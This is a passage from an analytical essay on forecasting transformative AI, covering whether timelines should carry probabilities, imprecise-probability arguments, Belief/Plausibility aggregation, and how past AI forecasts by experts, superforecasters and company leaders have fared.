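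In 2004, Nakicenovic developed the case against probabilities with Robert Lempert of RAND and two other researchers. Their paper, *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, described climate policy as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely different inputs are, or how to value the results. The researchers expected politicians to believe whichever probabilities suited their existing values. They also worried that a published distribution would look like a fact about the world even when it only summarized assumptions.

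In its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the IPCC set out both positions without settling the matter, citing Schneider on one side and Grubler, Nakicenovic and Lempert on the other. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019), Ho, Budescu and colleagues noted that users sometimes picked a few scenarios or assumed that all were equally likely, much as Schneider had feared. They asked experts to judge the scenarios' relative likelihoods. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* proposes calculating these likelihoods by comparing the emissions in climate scenarios with those in large sets of economic simulations.

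Climate researchers still disagree about whether scenarios should have probabilities. Lawrence and her co-authors, one of whom worked at RAND, argued in a 2020 letter that using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis for a climate risk assessment. In 2025, the EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, complained that climate scenarios still almost never have probabilities. Investors need them to calculate what an asset is worth, and policymakers need them to tell a remote possibility from an urgent danger.

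Official practice therefore followed Grubler and Nakicenovic, but Schneider was right about what at least some users would do. The history doesn't show whether probabilities would have led to better climate policy over those 25 years.

AI timelines depend both on facts about technology that may still be unknown, such as whether today's AI designs can reach AGI, and on choices, such as whether governments will slow AI down. The AI Futures Project separates the two by forecasting what will happen if nobody deliberately slows progress by much. An official considering a slowdown can use that forecast, whereas one that included the chance of a slowdown would partly be a prediction of the official's own decision.

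Even so, forecasts can affect how fast companies move. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore said it became more or less self-fulfilling, because chipmakers knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. An early date for AGI could push AI companies in the same way. This is a reason to be careful about publishing one, though a confident stance would presumably push companies at least as hard as a probability.

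### Scenarios, robust plans and triggers

People who withhold probabilities still need a way to make decisions. Lempert and colleagues suggest starting with the available plans instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer to create thousands of possible futures and see how each plan performs in them. They look for a robust plan, one that does fairly well compared with the alternatives in most of the futures. They then identify the futures in which it fails and look for cheap ways to protect against them.

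The analysts use probabilities only at the end, to work out how likely the bad futures would have to be for a different plan to become the better choice. In the earlier choice between a quick cybersecurity test and a training programme, that threshold was 29%, and a decision-maker only had to judge whether the probability was above or below it.

In RAND's 2026 report on AGI, Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and neglected. They recommend investing in things that would be useful whether transformative AI came in 2030 or 2050, such as staff who understand AI and can test new models.

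They suggest different timing for other policies. Safety measures should respond to what AI can do in the laboratory, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone can buy it. Support for research should continue whatever people think about timelines. Governments can wait to help workers until there are signs that AI is displacing them, but they need to set up the system for delivering that help years in advance.

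Sarma and colleagues also want governments to choose triggers, which are observable events that would make officials reassess their plans. For example, if AI completed a software project of several weeks on its own, officials would have to revise the assumptions behind any plan based on long timelines.

To use this trigger, the officials have to decide how to measure it. Suppose they choose a time horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks, at a 50% success rate on METR's tasks. Public models had reached 27 hours in November 2026, so the time horizon would have to double about 1.6 more times. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trigger would go off around May 2027. But the officials might want an 80% success rate on real work inside a company. Ramez Naam estimated that time horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, which is 8.2 doublings short of 80 hours. Even at METR's pace, the trigger wouldn't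 go off until spring 2029, and Naam found slower growth than that.

Officials also have to act when the trigger goes off. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating triggers as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to stay hard for years. People argued about what each result meant, and no single result led to a dramatic change in policy. A trigger can prompt officials to review their plans, but they may still disagree about what to change.

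### Hidden weights and late warnings

Choosing which scenarios to consider already gives some futures more weight than others. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* left out extreme "surprise" and "disaster" cases, which had the same effect as giving them a probability of zero. Sarma and colleagues mention that AI progress might stall for years but don't develop that scenario in detail.

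Adding one scenario can change which plan looks best. The table below uses the three projects from the earlier example. A is the quick test, B is the training programme, and C does equally well no matter when AI arrives. A project's "largest shortfall" is the most it could fall behind the best choice, which is one common measure of robustness.

| Project | AI within three years | AI later | Largest shortfall | Extra scenario: AI after 20 years | Largest shortfall in all three |
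|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With two scenarios, A has the smallest worst-case shortfall, so a planner who uses this rule will choose A. A planner who used probabilities would choose A only if they put the chance of arrival within three years above 37.5%. When the first planner adds a scenario in which AI takes more than 20 years, C becomes the best choice under the rule, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

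Lempert and colleagues admit that their method depends on such choices, and say it is in many respects more subjective than using probabilities. They still think it is better for deeply uncertain problems, because it makes people say which futures they are leaving themselves exposed to. This helps only if critics can suggest scenarios that the planners left out.

Refusing to give a number can also favour the status quo. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Consider a safety rule that does 1 unit of harm but prevents 20 units if transformative AI arrives within three years. The rule is worth adopting if the chance of that arrival is above 5%. But it fails their test, because it would do more harm than good if the chance were negligible. A government that rejects the rule for this reason is acting as if the chance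 were below 5%, even if it never states a probability. Molly Hickman similarly replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable way to decide who has to make the case, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast.

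Withholding numbers can also lead to too much caution. Sarma and colleagues point out that if mentioning a possible catastrophe can justify any measure, a government might spend almost without limit. The harm from excessive regulation is hard to see, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Without a probability, officials can defend restrictions as easily as inaction, depending on which they already favour.

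Finally, a trigger may go off too late. If AI can complete two-week projects by May 2027 and the AI Futures Project is right about when automated researchers will arrive, governments might have only a few months to prepare. Legislating better unemployment insurance and retraining could take years. Officials could set a lower threshold, say one working day, but METR's estimates suggest that AI passed it in early 2026. The trigger would then have gone off already, and anyone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s would consider it a false alarm.

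To choose a useful threshold, officials have to estimate how soon transformative AI would follow once AI reaches that threshold, and how likely a false alarm is. This requires at least a rough forecast of AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues accept that on the shortest timelines there may be no time to wait for evidence, and that many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready. They advise governments to start immediately with whatever they can do quickly.

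## Whether mixed evidence supports one number or a range

An official who asks for a rough forecast of transformative AI might get "about 35%" or "somewhere between 20% and 50%". Philosophers disagree about whether a perfect reasoner could ever end up with a range. If one could, "35%" may be more precise than the evidence supports.

### Two coins

Suppose someone has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got heads about half the time. The chance of heads on the next toss is close to 50%. A second coin comes from a factory that makes biased coins, and nobody knows which side it favours. Most people would say 50% again because they have no reason to expect one side more than the other, but they have no tosses to base that number on.

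Someone with precise probabilities can represent some of the difference between the two coins. If they treat every possible bias of the untested coin as equally likely, as Laplace's rule does, three heads in a row will raise their probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 80%. For the tested coin, it will stay at about 50%. Before those three tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are the same for both coins, but their forecasts for longer runs differ.

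People who favour ranges question the assumption that every bias is equally likely. If the factory made only two-headed and two-tailed coins, in equal numbers, the chance of heads would also start at 50%, but a single head would raise it to 100%. Someone who knows nothing about the factory has no reason to prefer either assumption.

Having little evidence doesn't always make an exact probability seem arbitrary. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, asks whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Hardly anyone has evidence either way, yet the probability should obviously be near 50%. He contrasts this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary.

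Forecasting transformative AI is more like the bag. Google DeepMind's report on itself and METR's report on Anthropic support different conclusions, and there is no close historical comparison. Giving each range of dates equal weight doesn't help either, because the answer would depend on how we divided up the dates, as it did with the climate scenarios.

### Sets of probabilities and suspended judgement

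The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that people with ambiguous or incomplete evidence should not have precise probabilities. In a passage that Elga quotes, he calls imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence". He thought that even someone with unlimited time and intelligence should have a range of probabilities if the evidence is vague.

We can picture an imprecise believer as a committee. Each member has a precise probability distribution that the evidence doesn't rule out, and the believer accepts only what all the members agree on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, each member updates in the usual way when evidence arrives. Suppose the members' estimates for transformative AI by 2030 run from 20% to 50%, and they all think a new finding is three times as likely if it will arrive by then as if it won't. The lowest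 estimate rises to 43% and the highest to 75%, so the range moves up without narrowing.

The committee also can't include every possible view. If its members' estimates fill the whole span between 0% and 100%, they will still fill it after the finding, because some members started arbitrarily close to zero. A completely open-minded person would therefore never learn anything. To avoid this, people who favor ranges have to leave some probabilities out, and their choice of limits can look as arbitrary as a single number.

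A person can also suspend judgement, which the philosopher Jane Friedman describes as an attitude towards a question. Someone who does this has considered the question and is keeping it open, unlike someone who has no view on when AI will transform the world because they have never heard of it.

Friedman argues that suspending judgement isn't the same as having a middling probability. If you know nothing about 20 unrelated claims, you might give each a 50% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true would then be about one in a million, but you could still reasonably suspend judgement on whether they all are, because you have no evidence against any of them. By the same reasoning, a forecaster can say "30% by 2030" and still treat the question as open.

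### White's coin

Roger White, another philosopher, objected to ranges with a puzzle about a coin. In a version adapted to AI, an insider knows whether a company's secret model has passed a difficult research test. You don't know, and your range for the probability that it passed is 20–80%. The insider paints over both sides of a fair coin so you can't tell heads from tails. She then writes the true answer, "passed" or "failed", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "passed" facing up.

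Before the toss, you gave heads a 50% chance. Now you know that the coin landed heads if, and only if, the model passed, so the two claims must have the same probability. A committee member who gave the model a 20% chance of passing reasons as follows:

- The model passed and the coin landed heads: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1
- The model failed and the coin landed tails: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

These are the only ways to see "passed", so the member's probability of heads is now 0.1/0.5, or 20%. By the same calculation, a member who started at 80% now gives heads 80%. Your belief about a fair coin has spread from 50% to 20–80%, which philosophers call dilation. It would have spread just as far if the coin had shown "failed", so you could have predicted before the toss that you would end up with 20–80%. That makes your original 50% look strange.

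Joyce replied that the word on the coin changes what you need to know about the toss. At first you needed to know only whether the coin was fair. Once you see "passed", whether it landed heads depends on whether the model passed, and you know very little about that. The range also leaves out part of what you believe, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes is a general limitation of ranges. All the committee members agree that heads and a pass now go together, but "20–80%" doesn't show this.

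In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey finds this reply inadequate. The Reflection Principle says roughly that if you know what you will rationally believe tomorrow, you should believe it today. Topey argues that Joyce's supporters must either give a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept a precise answer in White's case.

Each committee member obeys the principle. The member who started at 80%, for example, is equally likely to give heads 80% or 20% after the toss, which averages 50%. Only the range as a whole breaks the principle. White's case is therefore a serious problem only if a principle designed for precise beliefs should also apply to ranges.

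### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks ranges fail when people have to act on them. He imagines offering someone two bets, one straight after the other. If the bets are about rain tomorrow, they are:

- Bet A: lose $10 if it rains, win $15 if it doesn't
- Bet B: win $15 if it rains, lose $10 if it doesn't

Anyone who accepts both bets is certain to gain $5. If the probability of rain is *p*, Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 40%. Every probability is below 60% or above 40%, so someone who assigns rain a single probability will always take at least one bet.

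Someone whose range for rain is 10–80% would value Bet A at anywhere from −$5 to $12.50, and Bet B at anywhere from −$7.50 to $10. Neither bet is clearly good, so they seem free to refuse each one. But if they refuse both, they give up a guaranteed $5, even though they knew in advance that both offers were coming.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this. The person could bet as if the probability were 45%, the middle of the range, but they might as well have a precise probability. They could narrow their range to 60–80% after refusing Bet A, but they learn nothing about the weather by refusing a bet. Or they could refuse Bet A while planning to accept Bet B. Elga replies that the possible gains and losses from Bet B are the same whether or not anyone offered Bet A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to follow the plan.

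Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that people with ranges can choose sensibly. One way is to compare whole plans before the first bet. Accepting both bets earns $5 more than refusing both, whatever the weather, so every committee member would rule out refusing both. Elga would still object that people have no reason to stick to the plan once Bet B arrives.

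Sarah Moss defends ranges differently in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014). On her account, people with imprecise beliefs have to identify with one of the probabilities in their range when they act. She thinks critics' examples involving earlier and later decisions actually support ranges once we notice how complicated our intuitions about rational choice are.

Elga's bets show the risk of making decisions one at a time. A funder with a range of 20–50% for early arrival might reject every project that pays off only if AI comes soon, then every project that pays off only if it comes late, because none was clearly worthwhile. The funder could avoid this by planning its whole budget at once.

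### Scoring a range

Even if a range is reasonable, it's hard to hold forecasters accountable for one. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous scoring rule that scores interval forecasts with a single real number can be strictly proper. This means no such rule can guarantee that a forecaster's true range is their best report.

The Brier rule, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, is hard to extend to ranges. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20–50% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030, and we score the midpoint, 35%. The penalty is 0.4225 if it arrives by then and 0.1225 if it doesn't. Someone who says "35%" or "0–70%" gets the same penalties, so the forecaster has no incentive to report the true range.

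If we add 0.05 to the penalty for giving a range, "35%" will score better than "20–50%" whatever happens, and nobody will give a range. If we subtract 0.05 instead to encourage caution, people who believe 35% will score better by pretending to be less sure. The theorem shows that no formula of this kind solves the problem.

The result is especially awkward for Joyce because he also holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, or closeness to the truth. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the theorem in *Scoring imprecise credences* to argue that he can't keep both views.

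Ranges can still turn out to be wrong. If a forecaster says "20–50%" about 100 unrelated events and 90 of them happen, the range was too low. But this test doesn't reward forecasters for being informative, since "0–100%" would always pass. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a similar example in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, where a bookmaker has to trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens with someone who already knows whether it will. If the bookmaker can set separate buying and selling prices, the safe choice is to buy at $0 and sell at $1. The bookmaker then can't lose, but nobody can tell from those prices how likely the bookmaker thinks the event is.

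The theorem doesn't rule out other ways of finding out what a forecaster believes, such as asking for every precise forecast they would be willing to submit under an ordinary scoring rule. If a forecaster's range is 20–50%, each number in it is the best forecast according to one of their probabilities, so the full list reveals the range. But the list depends on how they make decisions. Schervish and colleagues show that someone who picks the forecast with the best worst-case expected Brier score would submit only one number, which here is 50%.

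Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, account for the person who will use the forecast. An official might say that she will choose at random whether to act on the bottom or the top of the range. The forecaster, who judges the expected score by the same rule, then has a reason to report both ends honestly. If the official revealed her choice beforehand, only one end would matter and the forecaster could make up the other.

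This would be difficult to use for AI timelines, because thousands of readers who make decisions differently see the same public forecast. Research on scoring sets of probabilities is also at an early stage. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the work closest to its own as mainly theoretical, without a fully operational procedure. For now, a forecaster who wants to be accountable can publish both a range, to show how little the evidence settles, and a single number for others to score.

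### Belief and Plausibility

In May 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), which presents a different way to report uncertainty. The paper starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. How likely are you to roll a star?

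Belief, Lohn's term for how strongly the evidence supports a star, is 1/6 because only one of the six sides definitely has one. Plausibility is 4/6 because you have ruled out only two sides. If you assume that the three hidden sides are like the three you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the hidden sides.

Lohn suggests that experts divide their judgement into evidence for an event, evidence against it and ignorance, with the three shares adding up to one. He converts these into a probability by dividing the share for the event by the sum of the shares for and against it. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would therefore both say "25%", although the second knows almost nothing. Splitting the second expert's ignorance equally between yes and no would instead give 49.9%, so the probability depends on the conversion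 method, which the evidence doesn't settle.

Lohn writes about AI catastrophes, but the method also works for dates. Suppose two experts are asked about transformative AI by 2030. Anna answers [0.6, 0.1, 0.3] and Ben answers [0.1, 0.5, 0.4]. To combine them, we multiply each of Anna's shares by each of Ben's and sort the results:

- Yes: 0.06 where both say yes, plus 0.24 and 0.03 where one says yes and the other doesn't know, for a total of 0.33
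- No: 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.24
- Neither knows: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- They contradict each other: 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31

Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and divides each remaining share by their total, 0.69. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance. Lohn uses both rules for experts with independent evidence. For experts who have read the same evidence, he uses logarithmic pooling, which multiplies matching shares, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to one.

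| Method | Yes, no, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.48, 0.35, 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Yager's rule | 0.33, 0.24, 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.30, 0.27, 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Under Dempster's rule, Anna and Ben together have less ignorance than either has alone, even though they disagree sharply. That could make sense if they had independent evidence, but AI forecasters mostly read the same reports, so logarithmic pooling usually fits better.

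The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when experts conflict. Suppose one forecaster gives a 99% chance that AI will arrive in the 2020s and a 1% chance for the 2060s. Another gives 99% to the 2040s and 1% to the 2060s. Neither forecaster has ruled out the 2060s, but each has ruled out the other's preferred decade. Dempster's rule therefore gives the 2060s a 100% chance, even though both forecasters thought that decade very unlikely.

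The rule fails here because it treats each expert's 0% as exactly zero. If each forecaster set aside 10% for ignorance and scaled down the rest, the combined share for the 2060s would drop from 100% to about 1%. Lohn accepts that the methods can produce strange and varied results, which he calls an important shortcoming. He also warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability.

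The combined numbers are therefore less useful than the answers that went into them. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against an event. Anna and Ben's answers show that they disagree about the evidence on both sides.

### When a range can't decide

In the earlier choice between a quick cybersecurity test and a training programme for researchers, the test was better if AI had more than a 29% chance of arriving within three years. A range of 20–50% includes that threshold, so it doesn't settle which is better. At 20%, the training programme is better, producing 4.8 units of benefit compared with 3.6 for the test. At 50%, the test is better, producing 6 units compared with 3.

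The official needs another rule to choose between them. If she compares the worst expected result for each project, she will pick the test, at 3.6 units, over the training programme, at 3. If she uses the midpoint of her range, 35%, she will also pick the test. But the evidence behind the range gives her no reason to use either rule, and Elga would say that a rule this strict undermines the reason for having a range.

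The range can still help her decide. Suppose she can also choose the third project, which produces 5 units no matter when AI arrives. It beats the training programme at every probability above 17%, and her whole range is above that, so she can rule the training programme out. She still has to choose between the third project and the test, where the threshold is 37.5%. Further research would help her only if it could move the whole range to one side of that threshold.

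### DiGiovanni's case against best guesses

In 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued against the common view that someone who has to make a choice should go with their best guess. He thinks this is often a mistake when we consider the very long-term effects of our actions. One of his examples is whether pausing AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. Someone might give this a probability range of 45–65% and say "probably" if forced to answer, but he thinks they need not believe that answer.

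He describes a way to tell a range from a precise 50%. Suppose you can't say whether a pause would help, and you learn that the number of people who have signed a letter supporting one has risen from almost 34,000 to 40,000. If you were at exactly 50%, even this weak evidence should tip you towards "yes". If you had a wide range, every probability in it would rise a little, but you would still be undecided. Many people may be undecided in this way about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2030, and a slightly better benchmark score wouldn't make them think it more likely than not.

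DiGiovanni also argues that we often have no good way to turn a range into one number, because equally natural methods give different answers. Forecasts based on time horizons have this problem. Models' time horizons must double about 12.9 more times to reach projects of a hundred work-years. Suppose a forecaster thinks each doubling will take between 3.6 and 7 months. Using the midpoint, 5.3 months, gives July 2032. Averaging the number of doublings per year, which ranges from 1.7 to 3.3, is just as reasonable and gives December 2031.

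In this case the two methods differ by only seven months, which would rarely change a decision. DiGiovanni's argument is stronger when the range includes both good and bad outcomes, as with a pause that might raise or lower the risk. He accepts that the ends of a range are also somewhat arbitrary, and that he can't say exactly why someone should choose 45–65% over 42–66%, but he thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single number.

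A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay replied that your best guess matters when a decision depends on the answer and there are only two options. DiGiovanni would let people choose on other grounds, such as a duty to stop a wrong happening now. A donor choosing between AI safety and work against factory farming could do that. This helps an official less when she is choosing between the test and the training programme, because she may have no other reason to prefer one.

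Other critics point out that precise forecasts of world events have done much better than chance, and that rounding the forecasts in the Good Judgment Project's data made them less accurate. DiGiovanni accepts that record but doubts that it tells us much about the far future. AI forecasts fall between these cases. The record supports a single number for next year's time horizons, but a range may better describe the evidence on arrival by 2050.

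## How well AI forecasts have done so far

Some of the dates computer scientists predicted for human-level AI have already passed. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues on how long it would take. The most common answer was more than 50 years, and the next most common was 50 years, which meant 2022. Nearly as many said 20 years, and they were wrong. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 41% of those who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

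*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports two polls and repeats the common observation that experts always put human-level AI about 25 years away, though neither poll fits that very well. In Müller and Bostrom's own survey, in 2012 and 2013, 170 of the roughly 550 people invited answered. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Only the first of those dates has passed, and no such machine existed in 2022. That counts slightly in the respondents' favour, though a forecast of 1% would have scored a little better.

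Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of the later dates or of any current forecast of transformative AI. But forecasters have also given probabilities for hundreds of smaller events, and the outcomes of many are now known.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of forecasts comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has led four times. It asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, provided nothing seriously disrupts science. The median forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The median moved much faster after 2022.

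| Survey | Respondents | Every task: 50% likely by | Every occupation: 50% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts didn't publish the last set of survey results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (roughly, "It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid", 2026) reports that 10% of the invited researchers replied. The survey probably under-represented people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws names from. The respondents also answered before almost all the progress that has since changed other forecasters' minds.

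The gap between the last two columns is hard to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date for occupations to the time businesses need to adopt the machines. But AI Impacts defines the occupation question by whether machines "could be built" to do the work, which leaves adoption out. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the two answers are so far apart (56 years in the latest round). Perhaps respondents think of nurses and judges when asked about occupations, but of puzzles and code when asked about tasks.

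Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. The survey asks some people, chosen at random, for the year by which AI will reach a milestone with a given probability, and asks the others for the probability that it will do so by a given year. The two versions should produce consistent answers, but a person asked both ways might name 2045 as the year with a 50% chance and yet give a 30% chance by 2045. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences in framing shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years, which is two or three times the change between the last two surveys.

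AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey against several other criticisms. Grace's team pays respondents, keeps the invitation vague so that people worried about AI aren't more likely to reply, and uses almost the same wording each time. That consistency makes the shift towards earlier dates more trustworthy than any of the dates themselves. Grace says the forecasts are rough estimates and that there's little reason to think they're highly reliable.

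In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions from the 2023 survey into one curve. The curve gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. He urged people not to reduce these forecasts to a median year, and complained that reports had quoted the task result far more often than the occupation result.

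Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, highlighted the reanalysis and offered a $10,000 bet against superintelligent AI by the end of 2028. A reader noticed that at least a quarter of the experts had put the chance of full automation by 2103 at 100%, and doubted that they were experts.

### The mathematics forecasts

Respondents to the December 2024 survey also forecast when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other significant open problems.

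A median forecast of 2054 doesn't rule out success in 2026. But if the chance of success were the same every year, a 50% chance within about 30 years would imply only about a 4% chance in the first 21 months.

The 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) did somewhat better, but their question was easier because it also counted AI that "substantially" helped people to solve a Millennium problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, so the solution came before the start of the median expert's 80% interval. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. But the experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave a chance of at least 50% by 2030.

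Todd, who sat on the panel, had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers, which AI was already solving, and problems that need a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated. It would be more worrying if the surprises kept coming in the same direction.

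### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the tournament whose estimates of extinction risk Narayanan and Kapoor criticised asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests, and both the superforecasters and the experts had thought the actual results unlikely.

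| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

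The results are better evidence that superforecasters were wrong about language models than that they are bad at forecasting AI in general. If we multiply the probabilities in each column, the experts' combined figure is about 65 times the superforecasters', enough that a reader who had trusted both groups equally should trust the experts almost completely on AI. But multiplying assumes the four results are independent, and a single mistake, such as expecting language models to improve slowly, could have made all four surprising.

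Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both the AI and climate questions. This happened to make them more accurate on AI, but they lost that advantage on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

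Participants forecast far more accurately than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts also improved accuracy a lot. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend, and even the median forecast didn't beat the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a person forecasting AI should be able to explain why they depart from the trend.

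### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

A survey that opened on 20 April 2026 asked how long a task AI models would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

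The panel's forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. By April, Kokotajlo had adopted a doubling time of four months, which would have given 6.4 hours by the end of 2026. The panel's forecast therefore roughly matched the older trend, though it was made after a good deal of evidence for the newer one had come in.

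Todd made the same mistake in early 2025. It was unclear then whether the faster trend would last, so he put his forecasts about halfway between it and the slower one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has risen from 2% to 4% is on course for 8% and then 16%, but he had been adding a few percentage points at a time. In October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened.

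| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

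Both of Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's. He gave intervals for his formal forecasts, and counts three of the five outcomes as falling inside them, though two of those three aren't final yet. In the two misses, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time. His count leaves out the 7% he gave to a Millennium problem. Including it would make three surprises, all in the same direction.

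Company leaders were the main exception to this pattern. Todd found that they were a little too optimistic, and that anyone who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This correction works well enough for product announcements, but nobody has tested it on waits as long as those in the leaders' predictions about AGI. In January 2025, Dario Amodei predicted 2026 or 2027. Tripling his longest wait, three years, moves the latest date to the start of 2034 and leaves a range of eight years.

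Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own. His selection leans towards benchmarks and revenue, which have both risen quickly. Forecasters might have looked less pessimistic if he had included more questions about robots, hospitals or public opinion. He forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026, which may turn out too high, although he expects the result to fall within his interval.

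He also points out that he and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But assuming that nothing would change would have been just as accurate. People who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2060 mostly agreed about the economy of 2026, so the accuracy of that forecast doesn't tell us which group to believe.

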